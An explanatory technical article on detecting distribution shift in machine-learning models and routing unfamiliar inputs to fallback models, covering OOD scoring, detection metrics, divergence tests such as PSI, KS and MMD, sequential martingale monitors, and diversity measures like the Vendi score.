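# Detecting distribution shift and routing inputs to fallback models

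## What distribution shift is and how a fallback system works

A machine-learning model learns from a collection of examples, and its developers usually test it on other examples from the same collection. Distribution shift is a difference between that training data and the data the model receives in use. It is common, and can occur when a hospital buys a different scanner or when a speech recogniser is used by people with a new accent. Sometimes the model still works well. When it doesn't, it tends to fail silently, because a wrong label doesn't cause a program error. One remedy is to detect the shift and send the affected inputs to a fallback, which may be another model, a simpler controller, a set of rules or a person. The model that answers by default is called the primary model.

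A small experiment in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) demonstrates silent failure. A neural network trained to classify handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.69% on test images. When given random noise, it assigned every image to some digit, because it had no output for "this is not a digit", and the probability it gave the chosen digit averaged 91%. On real digits that it misclassified, the average was only 86%. The probabilities for noise are high partly because the network's last step, the softmax, uses an exponential to turn raw scores into probabilities, so a lead of 3 points over a rival class becomes a probability about twenty times as large.

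Noise is an extreme case, but ordinary pictures can have the same effect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. This can happen because the classifier's training never required it to learn features that distinguish airplanes.

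### What can change

Write x for an input and y for its correct label. The training distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input and label in the training data, and the deployment distribution Q(x, y) gives the same for the data in use. Distribution shift means that Q differs from P. Either distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

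Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given its label. The usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the model was not trained on cartoons.

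In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so Q(y) ≠ P(y) and Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Diagnosis is the standard example, because diseases cause symptoms and the prevalence of a disease changes with the season. Suppose that 90% of flu patients have a fever and 10% of other patients do. If 5% of patients have flu, about a third of those with a fever have it. If an epidemic raises that share to 30%, about four in five do. Even though the symptoms of flu haven't changed, a model trained when flu was rare will miss cases during the epidemic.

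Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x), because the label has come to mean something else. In its pure form the inputs stay as they were. Americans call the same soft drink by different names in different regions, so a model that learned the names in one region will get them wrong in another. (The flu example also changes P(y | x), as the arithmetic shows. There the change follows from the prevalence alone, and the definition of flu stays put.)

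Real shifts often combine these three types. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still uses the same three headings, although the terms came into use with small classifiers. Work on image classifiers adds semantic shift, in which inputs come from a class that the model has no label for, like the airplane above, so any answer the model gives is wrong.

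Many detection methods use only the inputs, so they can miss a change in the labels. In the extreme case, the pictures stay the same but everyone starts calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". Every answer the model gives is now wrong. Dive into Deep Learning observes that this situation cannot be distinguished from one in which nothing has changed using the inputs alone. Detecting the change requires collecting new labels.

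### A whole batch and a single input

Engineers use the word "detection" for two different tasks. The first is testing whether a batch of recent inputs, taken as a whole, comes from the training distribution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) treat this as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the training inputs and recent inputs have the same distribution, P(x) = Q(x), and they note that such a test cannot decide whether any given input is unusual. The second is giving a single input an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, a number meant to rise as the input becomes less like the training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in distribution.

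A batch of inputs can shift even when every input in it is ordinary. Rabanser and colleagues built such a case by deleting some of the images of one class from a test set, which changed only the class proportions. *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* (2021) describes a more extreme case, in which a camera freezes and a visual inspection system receives the same frame over and over. If the frame is normal, a detector that scores inputs one at a time has nothing to flag, but comparing the last thousand frames with the training set makes the shift obvious.

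Some batch shifts are also no cause for concern. If a training set contains both day and night images, a batch from a single night differs from the set as a whole, even though each image in the batch is of a familiar kind. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) uses this example to argue that operators should be able to declare which changes they expect, so that the test reports only shifts that those changes don't explain.

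Conversely, a batch can pass the test even though it contains a few anomalies. One airplane among ten thousand cats and dogs hardly changes any average over the batch. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a software library that checks datasets, warns of this problem and recommends running both kinds of detector. Routing is a further reason to run both, because a batch test gives a result only after the batch has arrived and does not identify which inputs to send elsewhere.

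### The path of one input

Take a road camera whose vehicle detector learned mostly from clear daytime images, and a picture that arrives in heavy fog.

The primary model receives the picture and returns a label, such as "truck", with a probability for each class it has learned. A scoring component takes the picture, or numbers the primary model computed while classifying it, and returns a single score s(x). The score may be the primary model's highest probability, in which case a low value is the warning sign, or an OOD score, in which case a high value is. The router compares s(x) with a threshold τ, which engineers set beforehand using held-out data, and decides whether to use the primary model's label or send the picture to the fallback. For a confidence score, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives this rule: return the prediction if s(x) ≥ τ, otherwise abstain. If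 the threshold is 0.80 and the foggy picture's top probability is 0.62, the router sends the original picture to the fallback, which returns its own label or declines to give one. The system then logs the event.

Abstaining and handing over are the same decision up to this point, and differ only in whether something else is available to handle the input. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, a guide for software engineers, proposes a series of fallbacks in order of increasing caution: a smaller or more constrained model, then hand-written rules for the most common or riskiest cases, and finally a person. Its triggers include low confidence, unfamiliar inputs, and outputs that break a known constraint, such as physically impossible values. Checking for broken constraints needs no statistics. The guide also recommends writing the router as ordinary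 code instead of letting the model choose, so that the same conditions always lead to the same decision and an auditor can check it.

A fallback happens within one request, whereas in a rollback engineers replace the model for every later request. A log of fallbacks can help them decide when a rollback is needed. SE-ML advises recording which condition fired, which fallback took over and what it returned, and treating a rising share of diverted inputs (the deferral rate) as a sign that the data has drifted. This rate in effect combines many single-input scores into a batch statistic. The advice is sensible, but the guide offers no measurements to support it, and the deferral rate can miss a shift if the model is confident about the new inputs. If they resemble the noise images that the digit reader labelled with 91% confidence, a router with a threshold of 0.80 will not divert most of them,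 and the deferral rate will stay flat.

### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector that flags inputs as out of distribution can fail in two directions. Its true positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. In counts,

TPR = TP / (TP + FN) and FPR = FP / (FP + TN),

where TP and FN are the unfamiliar inputs it catches and misses, and FP and TN the familiar inputs it flags and passes. Moving the threshold raises both rates or lowers both, so a single pair of numbers describes the detector at one setting only.

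AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank inputs. In the digit experiment, the network gave noise an average probability of 91%, yet this probability separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually got a higher probability still. The probability was worthless as an estimate of how likely the network was to be right, but it could still distinguish noise from digits fairly well if the threshold was high enough.

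A system in use runs at a single threshold, which determines how many false alarms it raises. Benchmarks therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The best detector by one measure may not be the best by the other. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, found that the same detector scored best on both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly, but not for the ninth. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) recommend that developers write their requirements as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, because a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" can't be tested.

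Comparing results across papers requires knowing which class each paper counts as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and Li and colleagues both count familiar inputs as positive. Switching the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged, once the sign of the score is reversed, but changes the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Li and colleagues report that this rate averages above 60% for confidence-type scores across 14 image models, so a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images also accepts, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. With the unfamiliar class as positive, the same finding is a detection rate below 40% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The results were worse for BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right on 96.3% of test items from its own dataset, but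 a threshold set the same way accepted more than 92% of the items from each of two other datasets as familiar.

Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector detects 95% of them with a false positive rate of 20%. It flags 95 unfamiliar inputs and 1,980 familiar ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct.

### Different, wrong, and better handled elsewhere

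So far, the detector has been used only to determine whether an input is unfamiliar. The operator of a fallback system also needs to know whether the primary model will be wrong and whether the fallback would do better. These three questions can have different answers for the same input.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of test images in steps and measured an image classifier's accuracy at each step. Accuracy fell from 0.937 on the original images to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Nothing in the images determines the step at which they become out of distribution, so the system's designers have to choose one. If they choose factor 2, a perfect detector will reject every image at that brightness, including the four-fifths that the model would have labelled correctly. A shift is harmful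 if it lowers accuracy, and many shifts do little or no harm.

Errors on familiar inputs are the more dangerous mismatch, because a detector of unfamiliar inputs lets them through. Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images all came from unknown classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments. That share depends on the mix of images and could be far higher in ordinary use. If a model with an accuracy of 0.937 receives a thousand familiar images and ten images of things it has no label for, it will make about 63 errors on the familiar images and 10 on the others, and the perfect detector will stop only the 10.

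Mathematically, the gap arises because the two tasks have different ideal scores, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets out. For OOD detection, the ideal score is the ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), the input's probability density under the unfamiliar source divided by its density under the training source. This ratio doesn't depend on the model, so a good and a bad classifier with the same training data share the same ideal OOD score. For deciding when to abstain, the ideal score is the expected loss of the specific model on that input. Consistent with this, Shin and Kim report that detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse at predicting a model's errors than the model's plain confidence.

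Even a correct forecast that the primary model will fail does not justify a handover. What matters is the gain

G(x) = P(fallback right | x) − P(primary model right | x).

If a cat-and-dog classifier receives a picture of an airplane, a second cat-and-dog classifier can't help, but a person can say that it shows neither animal. Some inputs are hard for any predictor. Paplhám and colleagues split the expected loss into the part that even the best possible predictor would suffer given the same input and the remainder, which they call regret. If the fallback were that best predictor, a handover would reduce the expected loss by exactly the regret. When a blurred picture could show either of two animals, the loss is high but the regret may be close to zero, so a handover takes time and improves nothing unless the fallback has information that the picture lacks. Paplhám and colleagues also ranked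 fourteen methods on a set of images that about fifty people each had labelled. The ranking by skill at finding regret was almost unrelated to the ranking by OOD detection, with rank correlations of 0.18 and 0.04, where 1 means the same order. On a dataset of faces and ages, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a family of methods that target the gain from deferral directly. They train a small extra model to predict how the primary model and the expert compare, in order to find the inputs on which the expert is right and the primary model is wrong. The paper also provides a useful baseline, which is to choose the expert's inputs at random. If the primary model is right 80% of the time and the expert 95%, sending a random 30% of inputs to the expert gives an accuracy of 84.5%. A score that gives no higher accuracy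 at the same deferral rate is not helping to choose inputs, even if its AUROC as a detector is high.

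## Divergence statistics: testing whether a batch of data has shifted

A batch test compares a reference sample from the training data with a recent sample of deployment data. It returns a divergence statistic, a single number that grows as the two samples differ more. The operator needs a cut-off above which a difference counts as a shift, and this causes most of the practical trouble.

Banks use such tests because they don't learn until later whether a model's predictions were right. A lender that scores applicants by their chance of default over the next twelve months has to wait that long to count the defaults. In the meantime, it can check whether its current customers still resemble those in the data used to build the score, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*.

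### Comparing shares of categories

Suppose inputs fall into three categories, with shares p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in training and q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) in use. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ| = ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.20

Total variation distance runs from 0, when two samples have identical category shares, to 1, when they have no categories in common. A value of 0.2 means that a fifth of the data in one sample would have to change category to match the other sample's shares. The measure works poorly on continuous data without binning, because two samples of precise measurements rarely share an exact value and the distance is therefore usually 1 even when nothing has shifted.

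The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses the ratio of the shares instead of their difference:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

This gives 0.117 for the example, and 0.124 if p and q change places. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite when a category that occurs in p is missing from q. The population stability index (PSI), the usual choice in credit scoring, adds the two directions together:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ) ≈ 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24

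The sum is symmetric, but it is still infinite when a category is empty in only one of the distributions. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence where categories are small. It compares p and q with their average instead of with each other, so it never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), even with empty categories. In the example it is 0.03. When the data is continuous, all of these statistics also depend on the bins. For example, the PSI is always zero with a single bin.

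Industry reads the PSI in three bands: below 0.10 is a little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate one, and 0.25 or more calls for action. The example falls just short of the top band. These bands have no statistical justification, as Ba points out, because they ignore the sample size. If nothing has changed and the samples are reasonably large, the quantity

PSI × nm / (n + m)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples and r is the number of categories. For three categories, chance alone pushes it above 5.99 in 5% of cases. With 40 items in each sample, the example's value is 20 × 0.24 = 4.8, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 items in each it is 120, which chance could not.

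Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested how often a fixed PSI cut-off raises false alarms. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same 14-column table, so there was no real shift, and computed the PSI with ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2. Batches of 50 rows raised an alarm on all 30 days, and batches of 100 rows did so on 29. Batches of 200 rows raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days, and batches of 300 rows raised none. Ba's formula explains the false alarms at 50 rows. With ten bins and a large reference sample, an unshifted batch of m rows has an average PSI of about 9/m, which is 0.18 for 50 rows, so at least one of 14 columns is almost certain to exceed 0.2.

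### Comparing measurements and whole inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. It takes one column of numbers from each sample and returns the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of a sample at or below z. If the three categories were ordered levels, the cumulative shares would be 0.5, 0.8 and 1 in training and 0.3, 0.6 and 1 in use, so the gap would be 0.20. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed.

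The KS test looks at one column at a time, so it can't detect a change in how columns relate to each other. If someone shuffled the weights in a table of heights and weights, each column would keep the same distribution, but tall people would no longer tend to be heavier. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran several tests on synthetic data streams in which only the relation between inputs and label changed. In two of the five families of streams, column-by-column KS tests missed every change, even though the label was one of the columns. Tests on whole rows detected them all, possibly in part because the label frequencies had also shifted.

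Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one of these whole-row tests. It relies on a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and asks whether inputs are more similar within each sample than across the two:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here E stands for an average, x and x′ come from the reference sample, and y and y′ come from the recent one. The running example uses the simplest kernel, which is 1 if two items share a category and 0 if not. Two training items match with probability 0.38, two recent items with probability 0.34, and one of each with probability 0.32, so MMD² = 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.08. For numerical data the common kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A permutation test gives the p-value by shuffling the items between the two samples many times and counting how often the shuffled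 samples give an MMD at least as large as the real one.

MMD can in principle detect any difference if the kernel is suitable, but with a poor kernel it may detect almost nothing. When Singh increased the ages in one column by up to 20 years, MMD with default settings hardly ever raised an alarm, while the KS test did so on up to 90% of days. The computation MMD needs also grows with the square of the sample size, because it compares every pair.

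The Fréchet distance, familiar from the scoring of computer-generated images, summarises each sample by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together:

FD² = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr(Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_p Σ_q)^½)

The symbol tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The result is zero or more, has no upper limit, and does not come with a p-value. It cannot detect a shift that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. For example, a sample of half −1s and half +1s is at distance zero from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It also needs a lot of data, because with 2,048 features the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate.

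The last method turns the comparison into a prediction problem. It labels the reference inputs "old" and the recent ones "new", trains a classifier on half of them, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can beat 50% only by luck. This is usually called a classifier two-sample test, the name used in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier and computes the p-value by permuting the labels.

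The classifier's accuracy in this test can be used to estimate a lower bound on total variation (TV) without bins. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which is 60% in the running example. A real classifier with an accuracy of 58% would therefore be evidence that TV is at least 0.16, give or take sampling error. However, the classifier needs training data, and a poor one may miss a difference that a better one would find.

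### Why detectors look at model outputs

A small image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. Testing each pixel separately means 784 tests, and kernel tests such as MMD lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Many differences between pixels also don't matter to the primary model. Most detectors therefore first reduce each input x to a few numbers f(x), often the primary model's class probabilities or the features just before them. They then test whether f(x), rather than x, has the same distribution in both samples.

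Reduction can also hide a shift, since many different inputs share the same f(x). If a cat-and-dog classifier gives airplanes the same probabilities as it gives cats and dogs, a test on those probabilities will not detect the shift.

Rabanser and colleagues compared these choices in *Failing Loudly*, and later work still uses their study as a baseline. They took small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and altered the test images in ten ways. These included adding random noise, rotating and zooming, removing images from one class, and making adversarial changes, tiny alterations computed to fool the model. They applied most of the changes at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each of four combinations detected at a significance level of 5%, by the number of test images available.

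| Reduction and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels), KS tests | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Class probabilities, KS tests | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Classifier telling old from new | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

An autoencoder is a network with a narrow middle layer, which serves here as a 32-number summary of the image. The KS tests on class probabilities did best overall, which is convenient because any classifier already produces those probabilities. Surprisingly, separate tests on each number did about as well as MMD. The classifier that tells old images from new was nearly useless with few images, but an engineer can see what has changed by looking at the images it most confidently labels as new.

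These averages combine very different results for different shifts. KS tests on class probabilities always detected the shift with 20 images when the test set contained only zeros, some of them rotated or zoomed. They detected faint noise in only 10% of cases, even with 10,000 images. They detected the removal of images of one digit or object in only 7% of cases with 200 images and 70% with 10,000.

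Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2026, and their results differed from the published figures by an average of 0.03 to 0.05. Their breakdown by type of shift also supports testing model outputs. With 1,000 images, KS tests on raw pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts in the photographs, because such changes barely alter the distribution of any one pixel. In the original study, KS tests on class probabilities detected 83% of adversarial shifts across the two collections.

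### A faster detector for short windows

A KS test or MMD has to process the reference sample every time it runs, which is slow if that sample is large. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) compresses the reference sample into ten pairs of numbers in advance. The method scores each reference input by the primary model's confidence, measured by how concentrated its class probabilities are. Each pair consists of a confidence threshold and a lower bound on the share of unshifted inputs that should exceed it. The bounds are conservative enough that, for each pair, there is at most a 1% chance that any bound calculated in finding it is wrong.

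When a window of new inputs arrives, the detector counts how many exceed each threshold. If at least 40% should exceed a threshold and only 25 of 100 do, the shortfall is 0.15. The detector averages the shortfalls over all ten thresholds and tests whether the average is above zero. In one illustration with 1,000 images of unfamiliar objects, the bound for a coverage of 0.9 held, but the bounds for lower coverages failed, most clearly around 0.4. A monitor that counted only the least confident tenth of inputs would have missed that shift.

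The experiments used three existing models and 49,000 reference images from ImageNet. With ResNet50, one of the models, the detector separated shifted from unshifted windows of 10 images with an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.61 for KS tests on class probabilities. At 50 images the AUROCs were 0.95 and 0.87, and at 1,000 both methods were essentially perfect. With a synthetic reference set of a million samples, the detector took about half a millisecond per check, while the KS tests took 97 seconds. The detector's advantage is greatest with short windows and large reference sets. However, it responds only to a loss of confidence, so catching a shift that makes the model more confident requires a companion version that uses upper bounds.

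Almansour and Tonguz (2026) found in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* that window length matters for other tests too. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and ran them on another, where the smallest model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The batch tests in two open-source libraries generally detected the change more often as the window grew from 16 to 64 images, though one test did well even at 16 and another needed far more. Their main results cover only shifted windows, on which a test that always raises an alarm would also score perfectly. Scores for single images separated the two collections with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77, which illustrates how much a detector gains by pooling weak evidence across images.

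### Large samples and many tests

More data also makes unimportant differences detectable. With three categories and n items in each sample, a PSI above about 12/n is significant at the 5% level. For samples of a million items, this threshold is 0.000012, which in the running example corresponds to 0.13% of inputs moving from the first category to the third. *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025) calls this the vanishing p-value problem. Rabanser and colleagues found that even the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard benchmark, differ significantly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, a shift they judged harmless.

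A p-value shows whether a difference is likely to be real, so an operator needs a separate measure of whether it is large. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest effect sizes or the overlap between the two distributions (one minus the total variation), which is 0.80 in the running example. A sensible rule is to raise an alarm only if the difference is both significant and larger than some minimum. That minimum depends on how the shift affects the model's accuracy, so an operator can't get it from a divergence statistic.

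Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If a table has 14 independent columns and the operator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each column's p-value must fall below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. This keeps the overall chance at most 5% whether or not the columns are related, but it makes small shifts in a single column harder to detect. Singh concludes that the correction cut false alarms substantially, although the detailed tables show identical counts with and without it. For monitoring many columns, Ba proposes the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of having any false alarms.

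Neither correction helps if the two samples come from different parts of the data. Pullu and colleagues injected label changes into 137.5 million rows of an online shop's recommendation data, split the stream into 50 blocks and compared each with a fixed reference sample. KS tests with a Bonferroni correction flagged every block, including those before the change. Two columns contained identifiers, and they showed a gap of about 0.20 in every block because the reference rows came from a different part of the data. The injected change produced a gap of only 0.06 in the label column.

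A fast approximation to MMD, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, did much better. When the injection flipped about 5% to 10% of labels, the approximation flagged 80% of the changed blocks and 3% of the others. The 3% figure is slightly flattering, because the team had also used some of those unchanged blocks to set the cut-off. With fewer than 0.6% of labels flipped, the approximation flagged none of the changed blocks, even though each held about 2.75 million rows. The huge sample did not make the small shift detectable because the team had based the cut-off on the natural variation between blocks, not on the theory of random sampling.

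### Monitoring without an end date

The tests so far assume that someone collects a batch, tests it once and stops. A daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. A Bonferroni correction could spread the 5% over a fixed number of days, but a deployed model may run indefinitely. Tests that run as data arrives date back at least to Wald's sequential test of 1945, and *WATCH* (2025) traces the current methods to that test.

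Many of these methods use a martingale, a running quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes it as the capital of a bettor who gambles against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 and can't go into debt. The game is fair if nothing has changed, so the capital doesn't grow on average, but if the data has shifted, a good betting strategy makes the capital multiply.

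The monitor raises an alarm when the capital M reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality then limits false alarms over the entire run, however long it lasts:

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose a bettor starts a fair game with a capital of 1 and has more than a 1% chance of reaching 100. If the bettor stopped on reaching 100, their expected capital would be more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game.

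*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents such a monitor for robots. The monitor pairs each new input with an old one, and a classifier guesses which is newer. Without a shift, even a good classifier has only a 50% chance of being right. A correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, factors that average 1. The threshold is 100, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to reach the threshold. In tests with a simulated aircraft and a free-floating robot, the monitor detected gradual changes up to eleven times as fast as an earlier method, and always before the system failed.

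The size of the bet affects how fast the capital grows. With these factors, the capital tends to grow only if more than 62% of guesses are correct. In the running example of three categories, the best possible classifier would pick the newer of two items 63% of the time, and the capital would need about 470 guesses to reach 100. Multiplying by 1.26 and 0.74 instead would reduce that to about 135. Since nobody knows the right stake in advance, later methods adjust it based on past results. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) does this without weakening the limit on false alarms, because each bet depends only on data that has already arrived.

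*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) focuses mainly on the reference sample. Many earlier monitors rank each new input's score among all the scores seen so far. After a shift, the paper explains, the new inputs enter this pool and soon look normal, so the evidence of the shift fades. Keeping the reference sample fixed prevents this, but then successive ranks are no longer independent. If a fixed sample of 20 happens to leave a wide gap between two of its values, new scores will keep falling into the gap even though nothing has changed.

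Kuang and Xia worked out exactly how often this should happen. With n reference values there are n + 1 slots for a new value, and without a shift the t-th new value falls into slot j with probability

(1 + number of earlier new values in slot j) / (n + t)

If three of the first nine new values fell into one slot of a 20-value reference sample, the tenth falls there with probability 4/30. Betting against these probabilities gives a true martingale. (A 2026 monitor for safety classifiers, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, also reuses a fixed reference set, but checks its false-alarm rate only by experiment.)

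In one experiment, Kuang and Xia monitored an image classifier's uncertainty on a stream of heavily corrupted photographs. With 20 clean images as the reference sample, their method reached an 80% chance of detection after 28 corrupted images. A monitor with a growing reference pool needed 176, and an earlier method with a fixed sample had not reached 80% after 5,000. The version that did best in this experiment bets that uncertainty scores have moved up or down, so it misses a change that spreads them out evenly in both directions. A second version bets on a change in spread. Splitting the starting capital between the two detects both kinds of change but slightly delays detection.

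A small reference sample limits detection however long monitoring continues, because new data adds nothing to what is known about the old distribution. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and shift by half a standard deviation. With 20 reference values and a 5% limit on false alarms, Kuang and Xia's formula implies that no method that works for every distribution can detect the shift with a probability above 72%, even with unlimited time. The 5% is an average over possible reference samples, so the false alarm rate for a particular sample can be higher. Kuang and Xia prove that a method that kept the rate below 5% for every reference sample and every distribution would detect any shift at most 5% of the time.

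The guarantee also assumes that, without a shift, the data could equally well have arrived in any order. Successive frames from a robot's camera violate this assumption, because strange frames usually come one after another. Luo and colleagues therefore count a whole episode, such as one taxi run by an aircraft, as a single data point. As a result, their monitor can detect that conditions have changed over many runs, but it can't respond to something unusual that suddenly appears during a run.

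## Diversity statistics and how they differ from divergence

A divergence statistic compares two datasets, whereas a diversity statistic measures how varied a single dataset is. Diversity is appealing as an early warning because engineers can compute it from the training data before running the model on any other data, and a model trained on varied examples might handle unfamiliar ones better. The evidence for this is mixed, and some limits of diversity statistics follow from their formulas alone.

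### The Vendi score and category entropy

The best-known general measure is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng adapted from ecology in *The Vendi Score* (2022). One ecological measure of a habitat's diversity is the exponential of the entropy of its species' shares.

The user first chooses a similarity function k(x, x′) that gives 1 for any item paired with itself. (It must be positive semidefinite, a condition that rules out negative eigenvalues in the next step.) The similarities of all pairs among n items fill an n × n matrix K. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of n categories. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

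V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A set of two cats and two dogs, with similarity 1 within a class and 0 between classes, has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, so the score is 2. The set is as varied as two completely different items, which is why Friedman and Dieng call the score an effective number. The score ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. Partial similarity gives values in between. For example, two items with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75.

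When every pair of items has a similarity of either 0 or 1, as with the cats and dogs, the eigenvalues are the category shares, and the Vendi score equals the exponential of the category entropy. In the last section's running example, the training shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give a score of 2.80 and the recent shares (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) give 2.97. Merging two equally large and equally diverse sets that share no categories doubles the score, a property that *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls the replication principle.

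Category entropy depends only on the labels. Friedman and Dieng tested two image generators on a dataset with 1,000 classes, each a combination of three handwritten digits. Both generators produced all 1,000 classes. The exponential of the category entropy was 921 for one and 949 for the other, but their Vendi scores were only 747 and 867. The real images scored 951 and 944 on the two measures, respectively. The similarity function used a classifier's probabilities, so the measures can differ only if the classifier was unsure about some images. The generators apparently produced digits that fell between classes.

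### Mean distance and coverage

A simpler measure is the average dissimilarity of all pairs:

D = 1 − (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Average dissimilarity flattens out quickly as the number of classes grows. Two equally common and unrelated classes give 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles at each step. Average dissimilarity can also be high when a sample contains many duplicates. Friedman and Dieng compared generators of new molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. One generator ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by the Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

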